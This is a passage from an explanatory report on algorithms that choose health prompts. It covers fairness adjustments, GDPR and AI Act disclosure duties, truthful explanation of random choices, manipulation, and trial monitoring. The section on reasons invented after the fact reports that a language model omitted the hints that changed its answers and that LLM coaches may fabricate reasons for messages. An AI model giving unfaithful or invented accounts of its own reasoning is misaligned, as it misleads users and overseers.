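3. For each later week, it measures how far she differed from the model's prediction. It then adds that difference to the prediction for her counterfactual version, who received the same action.
4. It replaces her state with a list of all the versions, and her reward with an average of the versions weighted by group size.
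5. An ordinary learning algorithm trains on the new data.

Suppose patients in group A report an average pain level of 6 and those in group B an average of 5. A patient in B reports 4, so her counterfactual report in A is 4 − 5 + 6 = 5. Her list of reports is then 5 for A and 4 for B. A patient in A who reports 5 has the same list, so the algorithm receives the same input for both patients and must treat them the same way.

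In the second week, after a live call, the model predicts 3.5 for the patient in B, but she reports 3. If the model predicts 4.4 for the version of her in A, her new list is 3.9 and 3.

The method assumes that a person's deviation from the prediction would be the same size in either group. This assumption fails if, for example, people in group B under-report severe pain more than mild pain. More seriously, the method removes every effect of the attribute, including any that reflects real need. If older patients report more pain because they have more pain, removing the effect of age would deny them counselling they need.

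### The test on PowerED

Wang and colleagues tested the method on records of 207 patients from PowerED, a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week an algorithm gave each patient a recorded call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, or a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Counsellors' time was the scarce resource. The state consisted of two weekly scores, one for pain and one for how much the pain interfered with daily life. The reward was 7 minus a score for risky opioid use.

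The team compared four policies. In each cell, the first number is the share of choices that would change if the attribute changed (lower is fairer). The second is the estimated total reward (higher is better), with later weeks counting for less.

| Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (uses the attribute) | 0.44; 57.09 | 0.59; 57.29 | 0.61; 57.20 | 0.39; 56.87 |
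| Unaware (leaves it out) | 0.10; 57.01 | 0.10; 57.21 | 0.08; 56.96 | 0.21; 57.00 |
| Preprocessed | 0.06; 57.05 | 0.08; 57.11 | 0.07; 56.95 | 0.16; 56.93 |
| Random | 0.00; 56.61 | 0.00; 56.66 | 0.00; 56.53 | 0.00; 56.54 |

The full policy tended to favour patients who were younger, more educated, non-Hispanic or male. Random choice is perfectly fair by this definition because it ignores everything about a patient, so changing her ethnicity cannot change what she receives. But ignoring everything also makes it worse for patients, because someone whose pain and opioid use are getting worse is no more likely to reach a counsellor than someone who is doing well.

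The evidence for these differences in value is weak. The team estimated the rewards from past records of about 41 patients kept out of the training data. The results varied by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 between repeated runs, about as much as the policies differed. For ethnicity, the full policy scored below two policies that had less information, which is probably noise. The fairness figures also depend on a model, because the team had to simulate what patients would have reported if the attribute had been different.

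### Whether the algorithm should use protected attributes

Many companies hope to avoid discrimination by leaving protected attributes out of their algorithms. This can help a lot, but other data can still act as proxies for those attributes. In PowerED, leaving out sex reduced the share of choices that depended on it from 61% to 8%, and preprocessing then reduced that share only to 7%. After the team removed ethnicity, 21% of choices still depended on it. PowerED's algorithm used only two scores, and an app that also uses location, language and phone model would have stronger proxies.

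Using ethnicity carries a legal risk. Preprocessing needs each patient's ethnicity at every decision and can treat people who report the same pain differently. In the earlier example, a patient in group A who reports 4 has the list 4 and 3, while a patient in group B who reports 4 has the list 5 and 4. If the algorithm gives more counselling for more pain, the patient in group B is more likely to get it. Counterfactual fairness requires this difference, but someone who believes in equal treatment would call it discrimination.

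The law does not clearly favour either using or ignoring group membership. American clinics with federal funding face the greatest legal risk if they choose messages by race, because the government narrowed its rules in 2026. EU law forbids neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason, so an algorithm that ignores ethnicity could still break the law. Britain's Equality Act allows proportionate steps to overcome a group's disadvantage and requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

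A company can often avoid the dispute by basing the adjustment on the cause of the problem instead of the user's group. The walking app could ask all users whether they have somewhere they feel safe to walk, and stop recommending the park to anyone who says no. This would also help majority users who avoid the park, and it would not affect minority users who like it. The company would need ethnicity data only from volunteers, for the audit. But this works only if the company has found the cause and users are willing to answer.

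### The cost of fairness, and who decides

Critics also object that equalising results can lower everyone's benefit, for example when a company equalises them by helping nobody. Maximin, which puts the worst-off group first, avoids this but can waste help. In one of Killian and colleagues' simulations, it kept sending help to groups that hardly responded, and it wasted more as the budget grew. Programmes therefore have good reason to limit how much total benefit they give up for a small gain to the worst-off group.

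A company that reports how much a fairness adjustment reduces the reward should compare that loss with the gain from personalising. In PowerED, adjusting for sex lowered the estimated reward from 57.20 to 56.95, a loss of less than half a percent. But the full policy was only 0.67 points better than random choice, so the adjustment removed more than a third of the gain from personalising. Adjusting for education removed less than a tenth.

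No calculation can show whether a call should go to the woman who would benefit most or to the one at greatest risk. Keeping SAHELI's original reward would also have been a choice, because it favoured the woman most likely to start listening. ARMMAN's staff could object to this only once they saw whom the algorithm was selecting. Letting experts set the priorities is an improvement, but it still leaves out the women themselves. ARMMAN gives them some control by letting any participant request a free call by ringing a number and hanging up. A woman whom the algorithm ranks last can reach a health worker this way if she knows about the service and has a phone to use.

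## Telling users how messages are chosen

Users can question an algorithm's choices, or opt out of them, only if they know about those choices. The maker of an app that sends health messages could tell users five things.

| What the user learns | What the user can then do | Does EU law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm chooses the messages | Treat a prompt as an automatic suggestion, not a nurse's advice | Yes, for AI that interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious |
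| Which data it uses | Correct an error, or stop sharing an input | Yes |
| What it tries to increase | Judge whether the app shares the user's goal | Only in general terms |
| Why this message came now | Check the reason, and object if it is wrong | Only for decisions with a significant effect |
| Some choices are random | Avoid reading meaning into a prompt, or decline to take part in the experiment | Not expressly |

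A company can describe the algorithm, its data and its goal in a single notice. To explain why it sent a particular message, it needs a record of that decision, which many teams could not supply. In *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, Islam, Islam and colleagues spoke to four developers in Bangladesh, who acknowledged that current health apps explain very little. In *Digital Physical Activity Interventions for Mental Health Promotion*, Morouço and Ramadas (2026) reviewed 16 studies and found that research teams rarely specified their adaptive rules in full, though a team needs a written rule to explain how it chooses messages.

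### Duties under the GDPR

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, the walking company must tell users why it uses their data, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long the company keeps it. Article 15 lets users ask for a copy of their data. The preamble adds that people should know when a company profiles them and what the consequences are.

A company can meet these duties by stating its purpose as "choosing your walking prompts". The law does not clearly require it to say how the algorithm measures a prompt's success, such as by whether the user walks 500 steps or, in another app, whether the user opens the app. Users need that information to judge the prompts, so the ethical duty to disclose goes further than the legal one.

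Article 22 sets stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affect" them. The company must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. It must usually let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. If the decision uses health data, a consumer app will generally need explicit consent.

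### Whether a health message can have a "similarly significant" effect

Under the EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22, the relevant factors are whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether the decision excludes anyone. According to the guidelines, Article 22 does not cover most targeted advertising, but it can apply if the advertising exploits a known vulnerability.

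A walking prompt seems to fall well short of this, because the user can ignore it and would otherwise have received another harmless text or nothing. The effects may also be small. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a micro-randomised trial among people with high blood pressure, tailored notifications did not increase short-term activity or reduce salt intake, although people used the app more after receiving one.

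The opposite view considers the messages together, because one prompt is trivial but an algorithm that makes 180 choices over six months is meant to change how someone lives. A maker that advertises lasting improvements in health would struggle to argue that its messages have no significant effect. The threshold for a significant effect may also be lower than it sounds. The woman in the leading case, C-203/22, had lost a phone contract worth €10 a month, and the Court answered on the basis that Article 22 applied.

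A weakness of the cumulative argument is that Article 22 concerns "a decision". If small effects could be added up, almost any service that people use for months would qualify. Ordinary walking prompts are probably outside Article 22. The case for applying it is much stronger where the algorithm controls something scarce or where not sending a message is dangerous. If SAHELI, the system that ranks Indian mothers for a health worker's call, ran in the EU, its choices would probably qualify. A diabetes app's decision not to warn someone about low blood sugar might also qualify.

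Having a nurse make the calls may not take a clinic outside Article 22. Arthur Cox explains that in the earlier SCHUFA case the Court treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a third party "draws strongly" on it. If the nurse only phones whoever the software ranks highest, the ranking may also count as a decision in itself.

The United Kingdom loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025 but kept the restriction for significant decisions based on health data. British courts may consider the C-203/22 ruling but do not have to follow it.

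### What the Court required in C-203/22

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) decided what "meaningful information" means. A mobile operator had turned a woman down because software run by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

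The Court said the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because an ordinary person could not follow either. But a company cannot refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent changes in her data would have changed the result.

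Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. This can happen with pooled learning, because the odds in a rare context may depend on one person's responses.

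The "actually applied" requirement is hard to meet with an adaptive algorithm, because a description written at launch may no longer be true. The company therefore needs a record of the policy that was in force when it sent the message. The Court's suggestion about changed data also needs adapting, because a different step count would change the probability that a bandit chooses each message but would not determine which one it chooses.

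### What the AI Act adds

Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, while the penalties for high-risk systems were still on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). Its duties apply regardless of a system's risk class. According to Hogan Lovells, people must receive the required information by the time they first interact with the system.

Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system. Pinsent Masons notes an exception where this is obvious. The duty clearly covers a coach that users can chat with. It is less clear whether it covers a bandit that only picks prewritten notifications, since users never address it. According to Greenberg Traurig, the European Commission's draft guidelines interpret the duty broadly, so the walking company should include the one sentence needed to comply.

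If a language model writes the messages, its provider must also mark them as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. If an app infers emotion from biometric data, its operator must tell the people exposed to it that it does so. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* on 20 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow once translations were ready. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

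Article 50 does not require a company to disclose the reward or the reason for a message. Article 86 creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but few users of health apps will benefit. The decision must be based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The diabetes app is high-risk under the Act's product rules rather than Annex III, so Article 86 does not cover its users. An app that infers emotion from heart rate is listed in Annex III, but its users would still have to identify a decision that had such an effect on them. The right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the high-risk duties for Annex III begin.

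### American disclosure rules

No federal law gives Americans a general right to know how an app chooses health messages. The most detailed federal transparency rules for health decision software (HTI-1) apply to certified electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, developers of these systems have had to tell clinicians about the predictive tools they supply, such as what data they used to train the tools and how they tested them for fairness. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing these requirements. This would change little for patients, because the rules inform clinicians and do not cover apps that work outside the record system.

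The Federal Trade Commission can act against false explanations. If the walking app tells every user that it chose a prompt "because it works best for you" but chooses some prompts at random, the company risks a deception claim.

California's regulations on automated decision-making go further. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must notify people before using software in place of human judgement for a "significant decision", which includes providing or denying healthcare services. The businesses must also explain how the software works, usually let people opt out, and describe the logic to anyone who asks. Software that decides who gets a session with a counsellor would probably be covered, but an algorithm that chooses between two walking prompts probably would not. The boundary is therefore much the same as in the EU.

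Several states have also passed laws on chatbots that discuss health or offer companionship.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots that use generative AI | Say that it is AI before first use, after a week without use, and whenever the user asks |
| California AB 3030 | Clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that send AI-written messages about a patient's health | Say that AI wrote the message and how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it |
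| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Say that it is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and remind known minors every three hours |
| California AB 489 | AI that communicates about health | Do not imply that a licensed professional is giving the advice |

In 2025, Illinois went beyond requiring disclosure and banned companies from offering therapy through AI. These laws mostly concern software that converses or writes. A clinic in California would have to label a diabetes message written by a language model, but not one that a bandit algorithm picked from texts written by nurses, even if the algorithm had learned far more about the patient.

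### How to explain a random choice truthfully

Suppose an app chooses between two messages, A and B, and a person has walked after six of nine A messages and three of ten B messages. With Thompson sampling and a flat prior, the app then sends A about 94% of the time and B about 6%. When it sends B, an accurate explanation would be "The app usually sends you a different message, which has worked better so far. It sometimes sends this one in case it is better than it looks." It would be false to say "We chose this because it works best for you." "This one is an experiment" would be closer, but it implies that the A messages are not experiments, when the same random process chooses every message.

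Numbers can also mislead users. The 94% is the chance that the app picks A, but users could easily take it for the chance that A will get them walking, which the app estimates at 64%. Neither figure shows how much A helps, because the user might have walked anyway. To measure A's effect, the company needs to compare sending A with sending no message.

An exploration floor, which is a minimum chance of sending each message, adds experimentation that the user's own results do not justify. Without a floor, the app would send B 6% of the time because of doubt about which message is better. A 10% floor would raise this to 10% so that the company can keep learning. Users deserve to know about this increase because it means they more often get the message that is probably less effective for them.

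Explaining a choice is harder when it depends on context. On the afternoon when the user had walked 1,900 steps, the policy gave message A a 70% chance. To measure the effect of the low step count, the software can rerun the saved policy with a different count. Suppose the chance of A would have been 40% at 4,000 steps. The low count then raised the chance considerably, but "because you have walked less than usual" still overstates its effect, since for every 70 such messages sent at 1,900 steps, the app would have sent 40 at 4,000 steps too.

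The explanation must also make clear whose responses the algorithm learned from. If each response came from a different person, the data show that message A has worked better "for other users", but not yet whether it works for this one.

Researchers already tell people about randomisation without revealing each draw. In the *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), the team visited a class to explain that some students would receive AI feedback and others would not, and that this was normal. A constant probability is especially easy to describe. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses a trial of HeartSteps among heart patients to prepare a learning version of the software. In that trial, the software randomises activity suggestions twice a day with a probability of 0.5, so participants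 need only be told, "Twice a day, the app tosses a coin to decide whether to send you a suggestion." This explanation is accurate only until the algorithm starts learning.

### A specimen notice and a specimen explanation

The walking company could show this notice when a new user turns on prompts:

> A computer program decides whether to send you a walking prompt, which one, and when. It uses your step count, the day, the time and the weather in your town. The goal is for you to walk at least 500 steps in the hour after a prompt. The program learns every night from what you and other users did. Each choice is partly random. The program more often picks prompts that seem to work, but it also tries others. At least one time in ten it sends nothing, so that we can check whether prompts help. You can turn prompts off, or stop us using your responses to choose prompts for other users. You can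 also tap any prompt to see why you got it.

A user who taps the prompt from that afternoon would see this:

> By 3 p.m. you had walked 1,900 steps, fewer than usual for a weekday. This raised the chance of a prompt to 70%, compared with 40% if you had walked 4,000 steps. The program then used that chance to decide at random whether to send it.

The notice covers the algorithm, its data, its goal and the role of chance in about 120 words. It does not name the companies that receive the data or give the legal basis and storage period, which the GDPR requires the company to provide, for instance on a linked page. It also does not estimate how much the prompts help or warn that a message that suits most users may suit some badly. If the company has audited the app, it could link to the results.

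The explanation of the single prompt leaves out the weather and the hour, which also affected the odds. It also omits what the user would have received instead and why a low step count should matter. The reason step count matters lies in the past responses of many users, which the company cannot show without revealing other people's data. A longer version could include more of this, but fewer people would finish it. Explanatory material for digital treatments is already too hard to read, according to *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (Seo, Yook and colleagues, 2026). A company should therefore ask a few users to read its notice and say in their own words what the app does.

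### What explanations changed in Time2Stop

The most relevant experiment concerns phone use. *Time2Stop* (2024) tested an app that predicts when someone is overusing their phone and interrupts them. To carry on, the person has to type 12 digits. The researchers analysed 71 people aged 18 to 27. For four weeks each person's app switched daily between four versions:

- interruptions at random
- interruptions timed by a fixed model
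- interruptions timed by a model that updated every night
- the updating model with an explanation, shown as icons for the three kinds of data that had contributed most, such as location or app use

The two versions with nightly updates used the same model, so any difference between them came from the explanation. With the explanation, people's agreement that they should not be using the app at that moment was 53.8% higher, relative to their agreement with random interruptions. They also left the app 11.4% more often on a similar relative measure, but this difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

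There was no sign that the explanations reduced overall phone use. Compared with a week without interruptions, people opened the chosen apps 8.3% less often on days with explanations and 10.2% less often on days without them. The difference between the two was not significant, so the explanations may have had no effect on overall use. Among participants, 45% ranked the version with explanations first and 43% the version without them, but 19% ranked the explained version third, compared with 8% for the other.

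The researchers call users' agreement with the predictions "accuracy", which overstates what it measures. The model was equally good on days with and without explanations, so the explanations changed what people thought of its predictions. Some may have recognised a habit they had missed, as several said in interviews, while others may just have found the icons convincing. Time2Stop used people's answers to retrain its model, so if an explanation persuades users that a wrong prediction was right, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

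### Newer experiments on trust and reliance

Later studies mostly examine people who receive AI advice on a single task. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people spot bad advice, which participants overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the AI, and that reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on its right ones.

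Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their score. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated explanations as useful, but the explanations did not change how much they trusted the AI or how often they followed it.

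One health study found that the effect of giving reasons on trust depends on the AI's role. In *Generative AI in healthcare*, Wang, Legg and colleagues (2026) showed 98 British adults imaginary medical conversations with ChatGPT. Giving reasons raised trust when ChatGPT was explaining a doctor's diagnosis and lowered it when ChatGPT made the diagnosis itself. The comparison is weak because the medical condition changed along with the explanation. When ChatGPT made the diagnosis, it gave reasons for diabetes and pregnancy but none for chickenpox and eczema, so people may have been reacting to the condition.

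A review of 20 papers, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, also found mixed results. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* suggests that what matters is whether people can check the explanation, which would help explain the inconsistency. A user of the walking app can check "you had walked 1,900 steps", and may notice that she left her phone on her desk, but she has no way to check "this prompt suits people like you". A company should therefore prefer reasons that users can check, even if vaguer ones produce more walks.

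None of these newer experiments followed people who received health prompts for months. Their results are useful warnings, but they cannot show how an explanation affects someone who has already seen it many times.

### Notices that nobody reads

A notice can meet every legal requirement and still inform almost no one. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 74% skipped the privacy policy. Patients are probably no different. Li observes in *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots* that people opening a medical app typically pay little attention to its privacy policy.

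People may also accept an explanation without considering it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to check. People welcomed the explanations but accepted the AI's suggestions no more often than without them. The study compares this with "placebic" information, which reassures people by giving a reason that has no content.

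In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a stranger asked to go first at a photocopier. When the stranger had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the stranger was in a rush, and 93% if told "because I have to make copies". With twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference. A prompt to take a short walk is also a small request, so an empty explanation might work nearly as well as a true one. If so, a company that judged its explanations only by the number of walks people took could not tell which kind it was giving.

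A better approach is to spread the information out. The app can explain the role of chance the first time it sends an unusual prompt, and describe the reward on the screen where the user sets a goal. It can then ask a random sample of users what they think the app is trying to do. If most of them answer incorrectly, the notice has failed, even if every user tapped "accept".

### Reasons invented after the fact

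Many explanations come from a second program that examines a model's output and estimates which inputs mattered. Time2Stop used one called SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one changes the result, averaged over many combinations. These estimates can be wrong, as the Time2Stop paper acknowledges. Different methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction, and *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* raised this problem with Australian intensive care clinicians. With a small bandit, the company does not need such estimates, because it can rerun the saved policy with one input changed and report exactly how the odds change.

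Coaches that use language models are more likely to give users invented reasons for their messages. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* describes systems in which a bandit can choose one of four types of message and a language model can write the text. The language model may not have access to the bandit's odds, but if the user asks why a message came, it can still produce a fluent answer, such as one about the user's stressful week. A better language model would not solve this, because it would still lack that information.

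When the language model itself chooses the message, the reasons it gives may still be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. The rate may differ for newer models. It is safer for the software to take the reason from the decision log and use the language model only to put it into plain words. The software can then check that the figures in the text match the log. If the log contains no reason, the coach should tell the user that it doesn't know why the message was chosen.

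### Explanations that expose a sensitive inference

A truthful explanation can reveal something the user wanted to keep private or did not want to know, such as an estimate that she is stressed. Time2Stop showed broad categories such as "location" by default, and more detail, such as "time at frequent locations", if the user tapped. The researchers warn that very detailed explanations could expose sensitive behaviour, but some participants found the broad categories too vague to be useful.

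The company can resolve much of this conflict by keeping the reason off the lock screen, as it does with sensitive wording, and showing it only when the user asks. Hiding the inference altogether would be worse. If the app estimates stress but explains its choice only by "time of day", the explanation is false, and the user can't correct a bad estimate or turn off stress estimation. If a company would be embarrassed to tell users about an inference, it should reconsider making it.

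### The manipulation objection

A nudge, such as placing fruit at eye level, changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to choose one option, without forbidding the others or changing their cost much. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in *'Hypernudge'* (2017) that data-driven nudges are far more powerful because software can keep adjusting them to each person. She called them "nimble, unobtrusive and highly potent". A fruit display is fixed and looks the same to everyone, whereas a bandit algorithm records how someone responds, changes what it shows them next, and uses the result to influence other people.

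Yeung also doubted that notice and consent can solve the problem, and the evidence on unread notices supports her. Her objection applies even when the goal is good. A user may be glad to walk more and still resent that an algorithm has learned to message her at nine in the evening, when she is tired and feels guilty about the day.

The usual reply is that a disclosed and welcome prompt respects autonomy. The user chose the goal, knows that the app will try to influence her, and can ignore the messages or turn them off. Someone who asks a friend to nag her about exercise is not manipulated when the friend does so. In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On that definition, openness removes most of the problem.

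The reply works for the walking app's ordinary prompts, but disclosure is not enough, because people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. A company that openly said it sends whichever messages make users feel worst about sitting down would be honest but would still be treating them badly. The content of the messages therefore matters too. The company can have people approve every message before the bandit may use it, leave out those that rely on shame or fear, and reward the algorithm for the result the user asked for. It can also ask every few months whether the user still wants the prompts, since her wishes may change.

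Explanations can be nudges too. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) repeats a well-known list of seven goals for explanations, including transparency and persuasion. These two goals conflict if a company lets a bandit choose among explanations and rewards it when users walk, because the bandit will favour the most persuasive explanation even if another is more accurate. Explanations, like consent requests, should stay outside the bandit's control.

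### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all three of these conditions are met. The technique must materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A similar ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

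Most health prompts do not meet these conditions. A guilt-inducing text that gets a healthy person to walk 500 steps may be manipulative, but the walk does no significant harm. The ban is more relevant when a weight-loss app learns to send more and more exercise prompts to a user with anorexia. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the prompts impaired the user's ability to decide, which is difficult when each one was an ordinary reminder.

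The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company cannot defend itself just by showing that it did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. It is less clear when a technique that an algorithm found by trial and error counts as "purposefully" manipulative. The Act's preamble also exempts medical practices, such as psychological treatment, that follow the law and medical standards. Users who dislike being pushed towards a healthy habit will therefore get little help from Article 5.

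### Whether disclosure weakens a prompt

Experiments on simpler nudges suggest that a prompt would lose little of its effect if users knew how the app chose it, although companies may fear that it would stop working. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a form about end-of-life care had a preselected answer that might influence them. The preselected answer still had much of its effect. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, found that disclosure did not significantly weaken the effect of a preselected donation to climate protection.

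Both experiments involved one choice with a preselected answer, which people can accept by doing nothing. To follow a walking prompt, people have to get up, and they are prompted again the next day. Time2Stop is more like a walking prompt, and its explanations did not make people less willing to stop using an app in the moment. But those explanations gave users a reason to comply by telling them why the model had predicted overuse, without mentioning that a particular interruption was partly random.

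Telling users that chance helped to pick a prompt could make it seem less urgent. Labels can affect trust in health information. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that trust depended on both who had actually written the information and who was named on the label as its source. Hiding the randomness can also damage trust if users discover it. *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages* cites research in which mistrust was a key reason for abandoning health apps.

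The walking company could measure the effect by giving every user the basic notice and randomly varying how prominently the app mentions chance. Suppose a prompt raises the share of people who walk by 10 percentage points with a brief mention and by 8 points with a prominent one. The prominent mention would then lead to two fewer walks per hundred prompts, a modest loss in return for users understanding what the app is doing. If the prompts stopped working entirely, the company would have learned that they depended on a misunderstanding, and it would have to find messages that work even when people know how the app chooses them.

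## Monitoring and changing the algorithm after release

The walking app's privacy review, fairness audit and user notice describe the app as it was when they were written. The software updates its policy that same night, changing the odds of sending each message. A month later, an approval given at launch may cover a policy the app no longer uses.

Some changes come from outside the company. A watch maker can revise its step-counting software without telling app developers (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*). If the revision adds 10% to every count, a user who takes 480 steps after a prompt registers 528. That passes the 500-step threshold, so the algorithm counts the message as a success. A reward can also stop reflecting health when users change, as when experienced users of LowSalt4Life 2 choose low-salt dishes without opening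 the app.

### Learning within bounds, and redesign

The walking app is learning within fixed bounds if it recalculates its probabilities using the same inputs, messages and reward, and keeps the chance of sending no message at 10% or more. Its makers are redesigning it if they add a message or an input, change the reward, or lower that minimum. Ghosh and colleagues make the same distinction between updating an algorithm's parameters and changing its logic.

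A company can describe the bounds before launch, so reviewers can assess everything the algorithm might do within them. But the algorithm can still cause harm as it learns within those bounds. For example, an algorithm that sends the park message 90% of the time is within its bounds even if it reduces walking among minority users. The algorithm therefore needs monitoring as it learns, and any redesign needs a new review.

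Researchers have less freedom than companies to change an algorithm once it is in use. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call design decisions in a registered trial a "one-way door", because altering the algorithm midway jeopardises the trial's validity. A company can redesign its app every week, so it has more need to record the changes.

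### Oralytics: what went wrong during the trial

Oralytics, a programme that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, has an unusually detailed public record of its faults. Its ten-person pilot took place in spring 2023, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024). The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days.

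Participants received an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day, a form of Thompson sampling set the probability of sending an encouraging prompt, based on the time of day, the past week's brushing and prompts, and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The reward was based on seconds of good brushing, adjusted for a prompt's likely effect on later brushing. Every Sunday the software updated a single model for all participants with their combined data.

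The oral health trial team planned its responses to failure in advance. Each morning the system scheduled prompts for all of a participant's remaining days in the trial, and the participant's phone stored the schedule in case the server failed. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the faults that the system caught automatically.

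| Fault | When it happened | People affected | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learning service crashed | Two days in November, two in January | 23, then 24 | The phone followed the last schedule it had stored |
| The service could not read its database | One day each in October, November and February | 1, 1 and 5 | Each prompt had a 50% chance |
| Data on app use did not arrive or were unusable | Six days in November, two in December | 1 each time | The system stored the record but did not learn from it |

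The first two kinds of fault affected roughly 200 of the trial's 11,000 decisions. An earlier version of the team's monitoring guidelines explains some of the causes (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*). As more people joined, the learning service requested app data so often that another part of the system stopped responding to its requests. The team had not yet found why the database failed.

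Other faults did more damage. Early in the trial, staff noticed that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the server had sent some people blank schedules because it had not waited for all the schedules to arrive. An engineering error also ruined the data of seven participants, 9% of the total. A later analysis excluded ten people because messages had reached them outside their 70 days. Neither of the last two problems is on the list of faults the system caught automatically.

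### What the trial found, and what the team changed

The team does not appear to have published the trial's main result, whether the prompts improved brushing, but it has published a check on whether the algorithm learned anything. The researchers chose 16 situations and, for each one, simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference there. They then compared the simulations with the algorithm's estimates from the real trial.

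The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app, and that it does not help in the morning for people who already brushed well and used the app. In a third situation, the estimated benefit had risen over the weeks, but the simulations produced similar rises by chance. Anyone monitoring the algorithm on a dashboard could mistake a chance rise like this for real learning.

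The most revealing problem was that many prompts arrived after people had already brushed, even though there was no technical fault. Participants had given their usual brushing times once, before they started, and the system timed prompts by them throughout. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, examined 1,808 half-day periods that contained both a prompt and brushing. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. Some people's routines had drifted, and other people's had never matched the times they gave. According to this paper, prompts went out at the reported times, but the earlier papers put them an hour before. A log should therefore record when each message reached the phone.

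The team then redesigned the system for a second trial, which plans to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to the registry copy in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. The chance of a prompt is now fixed at 50%, and the algorithm learns only when to send it:

prompt time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty.

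With α = 1, a prediction of 8 a.m. and an uncertainty of one hour, the prompt goes out at 7 a.m. If the uncertainty is two hours, it goes out at 6 a.m.

The first 20 people to finish brushed within three hours after the scheduled time in 58.8% of the periods in which they brushed, compared with 48.8% for the times they had reported. For windows of two hours or less, the gain was not statistically significant. In the data from the first trial, the method did worse than the reported times for at least one person with an irregular routine. These results cover only timing, and better-timed prompts may not improve brushing.

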